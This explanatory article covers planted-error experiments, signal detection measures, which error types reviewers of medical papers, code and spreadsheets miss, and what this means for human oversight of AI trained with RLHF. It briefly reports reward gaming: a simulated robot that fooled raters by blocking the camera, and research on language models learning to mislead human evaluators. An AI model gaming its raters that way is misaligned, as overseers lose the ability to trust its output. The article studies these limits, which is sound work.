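# Why human reviewers miss planted errors and what that means for AI oversight

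## What is a planted-error experiment, and why does it matter for supervising AI?

A planted-error experiment measures how well people or machines check a piece of work. The experimenter deliberately adds mistakes to a scientific paper, a computer program, a proof or an answer from an AI system, then gives the work to a checker and counts how many of those mistakes the checker reports. The added mistakes are called planted errors, though some researchers call them "seeded" or "inserted" errors.

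In an early planted-error experiment in the 1990s, William Baxt and colleagues wrote a report of a made-up drug trial, put a known set of flaws in it, and sent it to peer reviewers at an emergency-medicine journal. Peer reviewers read manuscripts in their own field and advise the editor whether to publish them. When the reviews came back, the researchers counted how many of the flaws the reviewers had caught.

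Researchers invent a trial and plant errors in it because in ordinary review nobody knows how many errors a manuscript contains. An editor who receives three objections can't tell whether the manuscript had three problems or thirty. An error that the reviewer overlooked goes unnoticed unless somebody happens to find it years later. *The Peer Review Process*, a survey of the practice, accordingly describes the efficacy of peer review as difficult to quantify objectively.

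Comparing checkers with one another doesn't reveal the errors they all miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, wanted to test AI systems that review psychology papers and considered having them judge one another's reviews, but the systems might all miss the same errors. Human reviews would also make a poor standard because their quality varies so widely. Experimenters who plant errors know how many they planted, so they can calculate the share a reviewer catches.

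People who supervise AI systems check and approve the code, reports and proofs that those systems write. Developers use human judgements of this sort to train the next version. If reviewers miss half of the errors, their own records will not show it.

### Planting and counting

An experimenter can make up the whole document, as Baxt and colleagues did, or add flaws to a real one. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*) took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses to it. Schroter, Black and colleagues, in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), used three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, inserted nine major and five minor errors, and sent the papers to reviewers of the *BMJ*,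 a general medical journal. Some of the reviewers received training between one paper and the next.

Reviewers write free prose, so somebody has to decide whether a vague worry about how patients were assigned to groups counts as finding the planted flaw in the randomisation. Two researchers scored every review independently, without knowing who had written it or whether the writer had received training. The scoring is fairly reliable, because their counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

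It is less clear how far the task resembles real reviewing. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers belonged to a study. A few searched the literature, found the original article, and either assumed that the paper must be good or realised that someone had corrupted it and looked harder. Schroter and colleagues also suspected that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to condemn the paper. That would be sensible, because a reviewer who sees that the randomisation is broken and recommends rejection has helped the editor, even though they score only one out of nine.

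These worries are real, but they probably don't explain most of the misses. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, showed that reviewers who did not reject the papers had found fewer errors than those who did. Those reviewers can hardly have stopped early because they had already decided to reject the paper. Godlee, Gale and Martyn did not tell one group of reviewers about the study, and found no significant difference between that group's performance and the others'.

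Newer experiments plant fewer errors in each copy of a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI systems on astrophysics and machine learning papers, spreads twelve errors over three copies of each paper, so each copy normally has only four. The errors have three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant.

A harder problem is that planted errors may not be like the errors authors make by accident. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows the mix of errors in real psychology papers, so nobody can say how well a set of planted errors represents it. The result also depends heavily on which errors the experimenter plants. Litvak's first batch was so basic that the test was too easy for the AI systems, and it took several rounds of subtler errors to distinguish between them. A figure such as "40 percent found" therefore means little without knowing which errors were planted. Comparisons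 between checkers who faced the same errors are more reliable.

### Detection rate, sensitivity and response bias

The detection rate is the share of planted errors that a checker reports. Schroter and colleagues found that before any training, the *BMJ* reviewers caught an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in their first paper, a detection rate of about 29 percent. A miss is an error the checker does not report, and a false alarm is a report of an error that isn't there.

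A high detection rate does not by itself make someone a good checker. Suppose a document contains 100 statements, of which 20 are wrong and 80 are sound. Ana objects to 18 of the wrong statements and 8 of the sound ones. Ben also objects to 18 of the wrong statements, but he objects to 72 of the sound ones as well. Both have a detection rate of 90 percent, but Ben objected to the same share of sound statements as wrong ones, so he could have done as well by picking 90 statements at random.

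A checker's detection rate depends on both sensitivity, which is how well the checker tells wrong statements from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily the checker calls a statement wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study the limits of the senses, separates the two. It assumes that each statement gives the checker some amount of evidence of an error. Wrong statements give more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the checker has to set a threshold and object to any statement whose evidence exceeds it. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for wrong and right statements, and response bias is where the threshold lies.

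Both follow from the detection rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of sound statements to which the checker objects:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 1.28 and 10 percent becomes −1.28. A positive *c* means the checker is reluctant to object, and a negative *c* means the checker objects readily. The table adds a third case, in which Ana speaks up only when she is nearly certain.

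| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.3 |
| Ana, when cautious | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6 | +1.3 |

Ben's sensitivity is zero. When Ana is cautious, she misses half of the errors, five times as many as before, although she can tell errors from correct work just as well. She needs a reason to speak up more often, and training in spotting errors would not help her.

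A checker may find fewer errors because they have lost sensitivity or because they have become more cautious. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that false alarms increase in the first case and decrease in the second. The detection rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

False alarms are hard to count in a real paper because it has flaws of its own, so an objection that matches no planted error may still be correct. Neither the *BMJ* trial's main outcomes nor Litvak's benchmark includes a count of false alarms. The AI systems that Litvak tested made anywhere from 125 to 704 comments on the same ten papers, and the systems that caught more planted errors tended to comment more. Like Ben, they may have caught some of those errors just by objecting more often. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* deals with this by also having each system review an untouched copy of every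 paper. That helps a good deal, but untouched papers can contain real mistakes too, so some of the objections to them will be justified.

### Kinds of error

Checkers miss some kinds of error more often than others, so it matters which kind an experimenter planted. Five kinds cover most of the experiments, and they differ mainly in what a checker must do to notice them.

A wrong fact is a false statement about the world or about another work. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a team of AI programs that write and check papers. In some of its tests, the experimenters swapped citations, so that a sentence about memorising wrong labels credited a paper that does not support it. The sentence reads as smoothly as before, so the checker has to know the cited paper or open it to catch the swap.

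An inconsistency is a pair of statements in one document that cannot both be true. In the experiments in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a number in the abstract disagrees with a table, or the description of a figure contradicts the figure. A checker needs only the document to find the contradiction, but the two statements may be many pages apart.

A study with a faulty method cannot support its conclusion, even if every sentence in the paper is true. Biased randomisation, one of the errors in the *BMJ* papers, is an example. If doctors can steer the healthier patients into the treatment group, that group will do better even if the treatment is useless. To find such an error, the checker has to understand how these studies work.

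An unsupported conclusion is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies. One planted edit in *ScientistCrew* presented a result as "significant at every noise rate" when it was not significant at one level of noise in the data. Another extended a finding about one dataset to both datasets.

An omission is something missing that ought to be there. Litvak made omissions by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. From another paper, Litvak deleted the researchers' statement that they had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should wonder whether the researchers ran many analyses and published only the flattering ones. To catch an omission, the checker needs an idea of what a complete paper contains and has to notice what is missing, because there is no false sentence to find.

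These kinds of error overlap. An abstract's claim of significance at every noise rate is an unsupported conclusion, but it is also an inconsistency if the results section still reports the exception. Experimenters draw the lines in different places, so detection rates for "inconsistencies" in two experiments may cover different sets of mistakes.

### Training on human ratings

So far the checker's report has gone to an editor, who decides about one paper. In AI development, human judgements also shape the thing that produces the work. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages:

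1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human preferences.
3. The language model answers a large number of new requests. The reward model scores the answers, and the training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

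Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to score every answer in the third stage. The reward model usually gives each answer a number *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores two points higher, people should choose it about 88 percent of the time. Developers train the reward model so that its scores fit the choices people made. In practice, they repeat this process with new ratings and updated reward models.

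*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct; how a person rates it, typically alone and short of time; and the reward model's score, which approximates that rating. RLHF raises the score directly, but it raises correctness only as far as the score, and the human ratings behind it, track correctness.

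The method's developers ran into this gap early. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 account of the technique, describes people rating a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the raters as if it were grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. It is not obvious what cues would do the same for someone reviewing a forty-page report.

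Not all training depends on human raters. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a shift towards feedback from other AI models and, for mathematics and code, towards rewards that a program can verify. But feedback from AI models may pass on the judging model's biases, and much of what people want from AI systems, such as a sound summary or good advice, can't be verified by a program.

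Training data for work of that kind presents the same problem that editors face, because a rater who misses an error in answer A and a rater who reads a flawless answer A both record a preference for A. As the model improves, the errors that raters can't see might become rarer along with all the others, or they might persist and even multiply while everything the raters can see gets better.

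## How many planted errors do expert reviewers of scientific papers find?

Reviewers at medical journals report roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors that experimenters plant in a paper. Three research teams got figures in that range between 1997 and 2008, using five papers and hundreds of reviewers. It is unclear whether the reviewers failed to notice the other errors or noticed them and didn't bother to write them down.

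### The experiments of the 1990s

Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested whether reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reviews. To score the reviews, they sent a paper with eight added weaknesses to 420 potential reviewers for the *BMJ*, and 221 replied. Richard Smith, the journal's editor at the time, reported the results in *Peer review* (1997). The median reviewer spotted two of the eight, nobody spotted more than five, and 16 percent spotted none. Hiding the authors' names did not improve the reviews.

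About 35 of the 221 reviewers (16 percent) mentioned none of the eight flaws, though some of them may have made other fair criticisms.

In a 1998 paper in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Baxt and colleagues reported testing all of the journal's reviewers. They sent them a report of an invented trial, which claimed that the drug propranolol, given intravenously, relieves migraine pain. The report contained ten major and thirteen minor errors. Of the 262 reviewers who received it, 203 sent back a review. On average, they missed two thirds of the major errors and more than three quarters of the minor ones.

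The most worrying finding of the experiment is that 68 percent of the reviewers failed to notice that the invented trial's results did not support its conclusions. A busy doctor who remembers only one thing from a paper will remember its conclusion, so an unsupported conclusion is the error most likely to affect patients.

Of the reviewers, 199 also recommended accepting, revising or rejecting the paper. The 117 who wanted it rejected had found 39 percent of the major errors, the 67 who wanted it revised had found 30 percent, and the 15 who wanted it accepted had found 17 percent. Reviewers who found more errors tended to think less of the paper, but even those who rejected it had listed only about four of the ten major errors.

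### The *BMJ* trial

A few years later, Schroter and colleagues ran a much larger experiment to test whether training helps. About half of the eligible *BMJ* reviewers they approached agreed to take part, and 607 entered the experiment. *BMJ* reviewers work in many specialities, and a heart surgeon may miss errors in a paper on skin disease for lack of expertise. The researchers therefore chose reports of three trials about medical records and communication, which matter in every branch of medicine.

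Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. Then one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a training package by post, and a control group got no training. The second paper followed two to three months after the training and the third about six months after that. The researchers sent each later paper only to people who had reviewed the previous one.

Each paper contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter et al., 2008). They did worse on the five minor errors, finding an average of between 0.85 and 1.09, or about a fifth, according to Houghton's 2022 commentary, *Keep calm and carry on*. Minor errors may be harder to see, or reviewers may not have thought them worth mentioning in papers this bad.

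The reviewers don't seem to have rushed. According to a 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, the trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and the untrained ones 109 minutes.

The table collects the results for all five papers. It leaves out the minor errors.

| Experiment | Reviews received | Errors planted | Typical number found | Detection rate |
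|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | 221 | 8 | 2 (median) | 25% |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 3.4 (mean) | 34% |
| *BMJ* trial, first paper | 522 | 9 | 2.58 (mean) | 29% |
| *BMJ* trial, second paper | between 418 and 522 | 9 | 2.71 (mean) | 30% |
| *BMJ* trial, third paper | 418 | 9 | 3.0 (mean) | 33% |

These rates are all about 30 percent, but that figure may not hold for human reviewing in general, because all three teams worked with medical journals and had similar ideas about what counts as a serious flaw in a trial.

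The last two rows also slightly overstate how well reviewers do, because they include people who had received training and because many of the weaker reviewers had left by then. People who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, while those who continued had found 2.67.

Individual reviewers varied a lot. Houghton gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, whose average of 2.58 was the lowest of the three. If every reviewer had had the same 29 percent chance of finding each of the nine errors, and finding one had not made them more likely to find the next, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71), or about 1.4. The real spread was clearly wider, so some reviewers were consistently finding or reporting more errors than others. When an editor sends a paper to only one reviewer, the number of errors reported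 therefore depends partly on who that reviewer is.

### Which errors the *BMJ* reviewers found

In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not reject. So a large share of experts missed even the easiest of the nine major errors.

Those percentages imply that roughly half of all reviewers mentioned the randomisation in the first paper. If so, the average detection rate for the other eight major errors was about 25 percent.

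Schroter and colleagues say reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, such as why the study was needed and how it relates to earlier work. A reviewer can check every step of the method without finding such an error, because a study with a sound method may still be pointless.

There is some evidence that reviewers also miss problems outside experiments. At the 1997 congress where Godlee presented her results, other researchers showed that published reports of randomised trials often fail to mention previous trials. As Smith put it, they "do not place their work in the context of what has gone before". Reviewers had presumably read most of those reports before publication. This fits the experimental result but doesn't prove that the reviewers overlooked the problem. They may have pointed it out and been ignored by the authors or editors.

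### Did training help?

A day's training helped reviewers find about one more of the nine major errors, but the effect didn't last. In the second paper, reviewers who had used the postal package found 3.14 major errors on average, those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, and the control group found 2.13.

The control group found about as many errors in the first paper as the other reviewers did. It found fewer in the second paper than in the first, probably because the second paper's errors were harder to spot. If Schroter and colleagues had compared only the trained reviewers' scores before and after training, they would have seen a gain of about half an error and underestimated the effect.

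Of the workshop trainees who answered the question, 81 percent expected their reviews to improve, as did 82 percent of those who received the package and reviewed the second paper. Editors who rated the reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them saw much less improvement. The package group scored 2.85 and the control group 2.56, a difference of 0.29. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor.

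Six months later, the package group found 3.37 major errors, the workshop group 3.18 and the control group 2.71. The trained reviewers were still ahead by about half an error or slightly more, but the gap had become too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first scores and for the number of comparisons. This was partly because the control group's reviews had also improved a little, perhaps through practice.

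Training did have one lasting effect, which was that the package group recommended rejection more often than the control group. For the second paper, 92 percent of the package group recommended it, against 76 percent of the control group. For the third, it was 91 percent against 74 percent. Since all three papers deserved rejection, this could mean either that the reviewers' judgement had improved or that they had merely become harsher. In the terms of signal detection theory, training may have changed their response bias and left their sensitivity much as it was. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include a sound paper and see whether the trained reviewers rejected that more often as well.

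Later reviews of the evidence also found little or no benefit from training. The 2016 meta-analysis pooled the *BMJ* trial with three others and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials' results varied considerably and many participants dropped out. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of medical research, looked at ten studies and concluded that training "may slightly improve" reviewers' ability to detect errors.

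### Did the reviewers see more than they wrote down?

Some participants in these experiments think the counts are unfair to them. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argued this in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Smith had written in the magazine that peer review doesn't work, citing an experiment with eight planted errors in which no reviewer found more than five. His description matches the Godlee experiment. Greenhalgh had been one of the reviewers, without knowing it was a test.

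Greenhalgh recalled telling the editors that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. She listed three of the flaws and offered to write a fuller report, but they never asked for one. She could therefore have scored at most three out of eight, however many errors she had noticed. She was sure that many other reviewers would have done the same: "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline", and then return to their day jobs. She thought the *BMJ*'s staff treated reviewing as the technical task of spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement.

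Some reviewers surely do stop listing errors once they have found enough to reject a paper, but this doesn't seem to explain most of the low scores. If it did, the reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported the fewest errors, because they were the ones with a reason to stop. In both experiments that allow the comparison, they reported the most. Baxt's reviewers who wanted a revision had every reason to list whatever needed repairing, yet they listed only 30 percent of the major errors.

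Reviewers who notice fewer errors in a bad paper are less likely to reject it, so we can't use the other reviewers' scores to estimate how many errors the rejecters noticed. We can still calculate a rough upper limit from Baxt's figures. Suppose that all 117 rejecters noticed all ten major errors, which is far too generous, and that the other 82 reviewers reported everything they noticed. The average reviewer would then have noticed 70 percent of the major errors, rather than the 34 percent reported. If the rejecters noticed 50 percent more errors than they reported, which seems more realistic, the average would be about 46 percent. So early stopping could have hidden a fair amount of what the reviewers noticed, but on any plausible guess they still missed about half of the major errors.

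Other details support this. Greenhalgh listed three flaws, and if all three were planted, she did better than most of the reviewers, since the median was two. Early stopping is also a hard way to explain the 16 percent who found none of the planted flaws, because a reviewer who stops after finding enough to reject a paper has found at least one flaw. That flaw could be one the researchers hadn't planted, but this is unlikely to explain all 35 or so cases. In the *BMJ* trial, up to 40 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper did not mention its biased randomisation, which someone listing only the worst problems would normally include.

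The effect of training is weaker evidence. Trained reviewers rejected the second paper more often and also listed more errors in it, which would be surprising if rejecting a paper mainly led reviewers to stop looking for errors. However, the training covered what editors want from a review, so it may just have taught reviewers to write longer lists.

Greenhalgh's other point was that reviewers should be judged on their judgement. They did better on that measure, though still not well. In Baxt's experiment, 59 percent of those who made a recommendation wanted to reject the paper. In the *BMJ* trial, the first paper had nine major errors in it, and 70 percent of the reviewers who carried on after it had recommended rejecting it, compared with 58 percent of those who dropped out.

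Whether a reviewer's verdict or list of errors matters more depends on how the review will be used. An editor who is going to reject a paper doesn't need a complete list. Someone who plans to correct and use a report from an AI system needs the reviewer to find every serious mistake. Training on human ratings uses verdicts and usually no list, so the relevant finding for training is that many experts gave lenient verdicts, and that these experts had found fewer errors.

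### Would several reviewers find the rest?

Journals usually send a paper to two or three reviewers, so a single reviewer's performance understates what a journal might catch. If each reviewer independently had a 30 percent chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together find about 66 percent of the errors on average (1 − 0.7³).

In practice they would probably find fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. For example, if a paper has an obvious error that 55 percent of reviewers find and an obscure one that 5 percent find, the average detection rate is again 30 percent. Three reviewers have a 91 percent chance of catching the obvious error and a 14 percent chance of catching the obscure one, so on average they catch about 53 percent of the errors. Additional reviewers would mostly report the obvious error again.

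The *BMJ* results suggest that reviewers of real papers somewhat tend to catch the same errors, since the randomisation error was the one they caught most often in every paper. But reviewers with different backgrounds may notice different things, and an editor may choose a statistician and a clinician for that reason. None of these experiments tested such a panel. They also left out the rest of the review process, in which editors read the paper themselves, authors respond and reviewers sometimes see a second version.

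### What the results can show about reviewing today

The participants were not a random sample of reviewers. Around half of those invited to the *BMJ* trial declined, and nearly half of those who received Godlee's paper never replied. Reviewers who stayed in the *BMJ* trial were better at finding errors than those who left, so the volunteers may well have been better than those who declined. Houghton also mentions as limitations that the reviewers were all in the UK and that some may have been unfamiliar with randomised trials and might have done better with another kind of study.

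The test papers were also worse than those the *BMJ* would normally send its reviewers, as Schroter and colleagues admit. This could have made the task easier, because there were so many errors to find, or harder, because reviewers trust a journal to have rejected the worst papers already. The number of errors reviewers find can also depend on the paper's result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a trial in which reviewers found more errors in a paper reporting no difference than in an otherwise identical one reporting a positive result.

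The evidence is also old. Baxt's reviewers read their paper in the 1990s, and the *BMJ* trial appeared in 2004, so the reviewers couldn't ask a language model to look for mistakes. Medical journals now rely more on checklists of what a trial report should contain, although Cochrane found that emailing reviewers reminders of the checklist items probably makes little or no difference to how complete the published papers are.

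The 30 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the detection rate of today's peer review. The experiments do show that experts can spend nearly two hours on a paper, knowing it is part of a study, and still not mention most of its serious errors. There is no obvious reason why someone reading alone today, without software, would do much better. Some patterns within the experiments, such as the large differences between reviewers and the tendency of lenient reviewers to find fewer errors, are more likely than the rate to hold elsewhere.

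It is much harder to draw conclusions about work outside medicine. The *BMJ* reviewers had only the authors' account of the trial and could not watch the doctors assign the patients. But a reviewer can run a computer program or work through each step of a proof again.

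## Which kinds of error get past checkers most often?

Checkers most often miss things that a document leaves out and numbers that contradict each other. They are best at catching familiar types of error, such as a well-known security flaw or a typing slip in a short formula. This order roughly holds in medicine, software and spreadsheets, although the experiments used very different checkers and their results sometimes conflict.

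Checkers may catch some errors more often because those errors are visible in one place, while finding others requires comparing two distant passages, redoing a calculation or noticing that something is absent. It would count against this explanation if most checkers missed an error in plain view on one line, or if they caught omissions as often as wrong statements.

### Inconsistencies

Most people who searched a paper containing 39 discrepancies, or inconsistencies, found none of them. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues gave 260 people a published report on a stem-cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures. The discrepancies were already in the published report rather than planted for the study. The researchers knew of 37 before they started, and the readers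 found two more.

The 260 readers had 10,140 chances in total to spot one of the 39 discrepancies. Even with generous scoring, they spotted one only 474 times, or 4.7 percent of the time. The best reader found 26, but 62 percent found none and only 30 readers found four or more. Readers who gave several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in it.

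Half of the readers were medical students, who did slightly worse than the rest, but the others also found a median of zero errors. Even readers who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5 percent of the errors.

Readers most often noticed a discrepancy in how well the patients' hearts pumped at the start of the study, when the treated and untreated groups differed significantly. Even so, 82 percent missed it. Nobody noticed that the paper's figures imply a patient who scored −24.8 on a scale of heart-failure severity that has no negative values. This is understandable, since the impossible score is only implied. Other discrepancies appear directly in the paper. One table gives a measure of oxygen use that went from 1546 to 1539 but lists the change as −29.3 instead of −7. At least 82 percent of readers missed that too.

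Many participants don't seem to have been searching for contradictions. When the researchers asked them afterwards what they had been doing, many said they had looked for possible conclusions in the results or compared the two groups of patients. Only 30 percent described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables.

People who know how to search seem to do far better in about the same time. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015), three scientists independently searched 100 trial reports, half of them retracted. With a senior colleague, they then agreed on a total of 479 discrepancies. The average scientist had found about 46 percent of these, spending a median of 23 minutes on each report. The 260 readers had spent a median of 20 minutes. The 46 percent overstates the scientists'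 success, because the total leaves out whatever all four people missed, and these reports may have been easier to check. But these two factors probably don't explain a nearly tenfold difference.

Even these scientists' findings overlapped surprisingly little. All three found 69 of the discrepancies, but 299 (62 percent) were found by only one scientist. If every discrepancy had been equally hard to find, we would expect all three to have found only about 7, given how many were found by just one or just two of them. So some discrepancies were easy to find, but a great many were hard.

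Many of these errors had survived peer review and years of reading. Of the 50 reports that journals had not retracted, 24 contained at least one discrepancy. Thirteen of the 100 reports had drawn a published letter or critical editorial, but only two of the letters mentioned a discrepancy. Discrepancies can be a warning sign, as the retracted reports contained 348 of the 479 discrepancies found.

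Neither paper gives separate detection rates for contradictions on one line and contradictions many pages apart, which would have tested the single-spot explanation directly. There is a little evidence on discrepancies between a paper and a separate document, the public registration in which the researchers declared in advance what they would measure. The systematic review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions a trial that tried to reduce published discrepancies by sending peer reviewers information about the registration. The trial found no effect. Giving reviewers this information may not be enough if they still have to compare it with the paper themselves.

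### Omissions

Peer review leaves most omissions in place. In *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (2014), Hopewell, Collins and colleagues compared the submitted and final versions of 93 trial reports from the BMC medical journals, which put every version and review online. They checked each version for the items on CONSORT, a standard checklist of what a trial report should contain. We can calculate from their counts how often an item missing from the submitted version was added by the final one.

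| Item | Reports missing it at submission | Reports that added it during review |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) |
| How the researchers produced the random sequence | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| Calculation of the sample size | 41 | 9 (22%) |
| Who knew which treatment each patient received | 57 | 11 (19%) |
| How the researchers concealed upcoming assignments | 59 | 9 (15%) |
| Harms to patients | 62 | 2 (3%) |
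| Where to find the trial's protocol | 85 | 1 (1%) |

Concealing assignments guards against biased randomisation, the error that the *BMJ* reviewers caught most often, but 50 of the 93 reports did not explain how the researchers had concealed the assignments. In 51 reports, the results for the main outcome were inadequate, for example because they lacked an effect size or margin of uncertainty. None of those 51 reports gained the missing results through peer review.

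These percentages are not detection rates, and they could mislead in either direction. Reviewers may have noticed an omission but thought it too minor to mention. The sample also includes only published reports, so it excludes any paper rejected because of reviewers' objections to what it left out. But reviewers didn't prompt all of the additions. They mentioned registration in only 11 manuscripts, so someone else, probably the journal's staff, must have prompted at least half of the 22 additions.

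The missing information stayed missing mainly because reviewers didn't ask for it. Reviewers commented on randomisation or blinding in 29 manuscripts, and the authors improved the report in 27 of them. Reviewers also contributed to a few omissions. In 15 papers, the authors added analyses that a reviewer had requested but didn't tell readers that these were not in the original plan.

Frustratingly, the omissions were easy to find with a list. Hopewell and colleagues needed 15 to 20 minutes to check a report against the CONSORT items, a fraction of the time the *BMJ* reviewers spent on a paper.

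### Security flaws in code

A code reviewer usually has everything needed to find a mistake. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested how much that helps by asking 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' holidays. The participants did not know the experiment was about security.

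Each participant received code with one of two security flaws, assigned at random. In both cases the program used whatever the user typed without checking it properly. In one version it pasted the text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type something that changed the command's meaning. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks and even in jokes about programmers. In the other version, the program accepted a quantity without checking that it was within sensible limits, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number.

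Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 found it (65 percent). Of the 66 who received the unchecked quantity, 14 found it (21 percent). Reviewers could find either flaw from the code on the screen, and the fixes are similar. Participants who caught the SQL injection mostly said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before.

The experimenters then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it on the second look. One participant explained that they had been "looking mainly for good programming practices" the first time. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity, only 7 found it after the warning, so 68 percent of everyone who reviewed code with that flaw never found it.

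The code also had an ordinary bug that made it go wrong in an unusual case, and about half of the participants found it. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

The volunteers came from web forums and the researchers' own contacts, and each group saw only one flaw, so the exact percentages may not apply to other flaws, though Braz and colleagues cite earlier work in which manual review of web applications with SQL injections was also fairly ineffective. The difference between the two flaws is more trustworthy than either rate because the volunteers were randomly assigned to one flaw or the other.

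### Spreadsheets

People who inspect spreadsheets usually find between half and four fifths of the planted errors, a higher share than reviewers of medical papers find. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and made sure they didn't rush. Working alone, they found 63 percent of the errors. After they inspected it again in groups of three, the figure rose to 83 percent.

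If each member's chance of finding an error had been independent of the others', the groups would have found 95 percent of the errors. They found fewer, so members of the same group tended to miss the same errors. The meetings didn't help with those, since every error a group found had already been found by at least one member working alone.

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that the students in this experiment detected omissions much less often than typing errors or mistakes in reasoning. According to Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), people catch close to 90 percent of errors only for typing errors and wrong cell references in short formulas, and they do far worse with faulty logic, long formulas and omissions.

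The most detailed breakdown comes from an experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average, to find them. They found 37 percent overall, but the rates for single errors ran from 2 to 58 percent:

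- Between 51 and 58 percent of people noticed most of the mistakes in a formula's structure, such as a sum that covered the wrong cells or an operation in the wrong order.
- 32 percent noticed a typing error in the data, which looks like any other number.
- 15 percent noticed a number that the program had stored as text.
- 6 percent noticed an error in a lookup function, which fetches a value from a table.
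- 2 percent noticed a Y2K problem, in which software misreads the century of a date.

The error that people caught most often, at 58 percent, was a formula that left out a variable. This is probably a different kind of omission from the kind in Panko's finding, which it seems to contradict. Someone who reads a profit formula that includes revenue but no costs can see that it looks wrong. If the whole row for a cost is missing, every remaining formula can look sensible. Aurigemma and Panko point out that Anderson's spreadsheet contained few errors where the author had left out required logic.

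Errors of the same broad type can differ widely in how often people find them. Anderson planted two errors involving COUNTIF, a spreadsheet function that counts the cells meeting a condition, and 51 percent of people found one while 8 percent found the other.

Software that scans spreadsheets for suspicious cells tended to miss different errors than people did. The 11 tools that Anderson tried scored 27 percent on average, which was worse than people. They scored 82 percent on the number stored as text but zero on the typing error in the data.

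Aurigemma and Panko also checked whether planting makes errors artificially easy or hard to find. They had students review spreadsheets that other students had built and that still contained the builders' own mistakes. The reviewers found 54 of 97 errors, or 56 percent, which is within the usual range for planted errors. This gives some reassurance that planted errors are about as hard to find as natural ones, at least in simple spreadsheets.

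### Errors in published AI papers

Errors in papers that reviewers have already approved also show what they miss. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched for such errors in 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research, the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. They built a checker from the language model GPT-5 and told it to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. A second run of the model then checked the list to remove false alarms.

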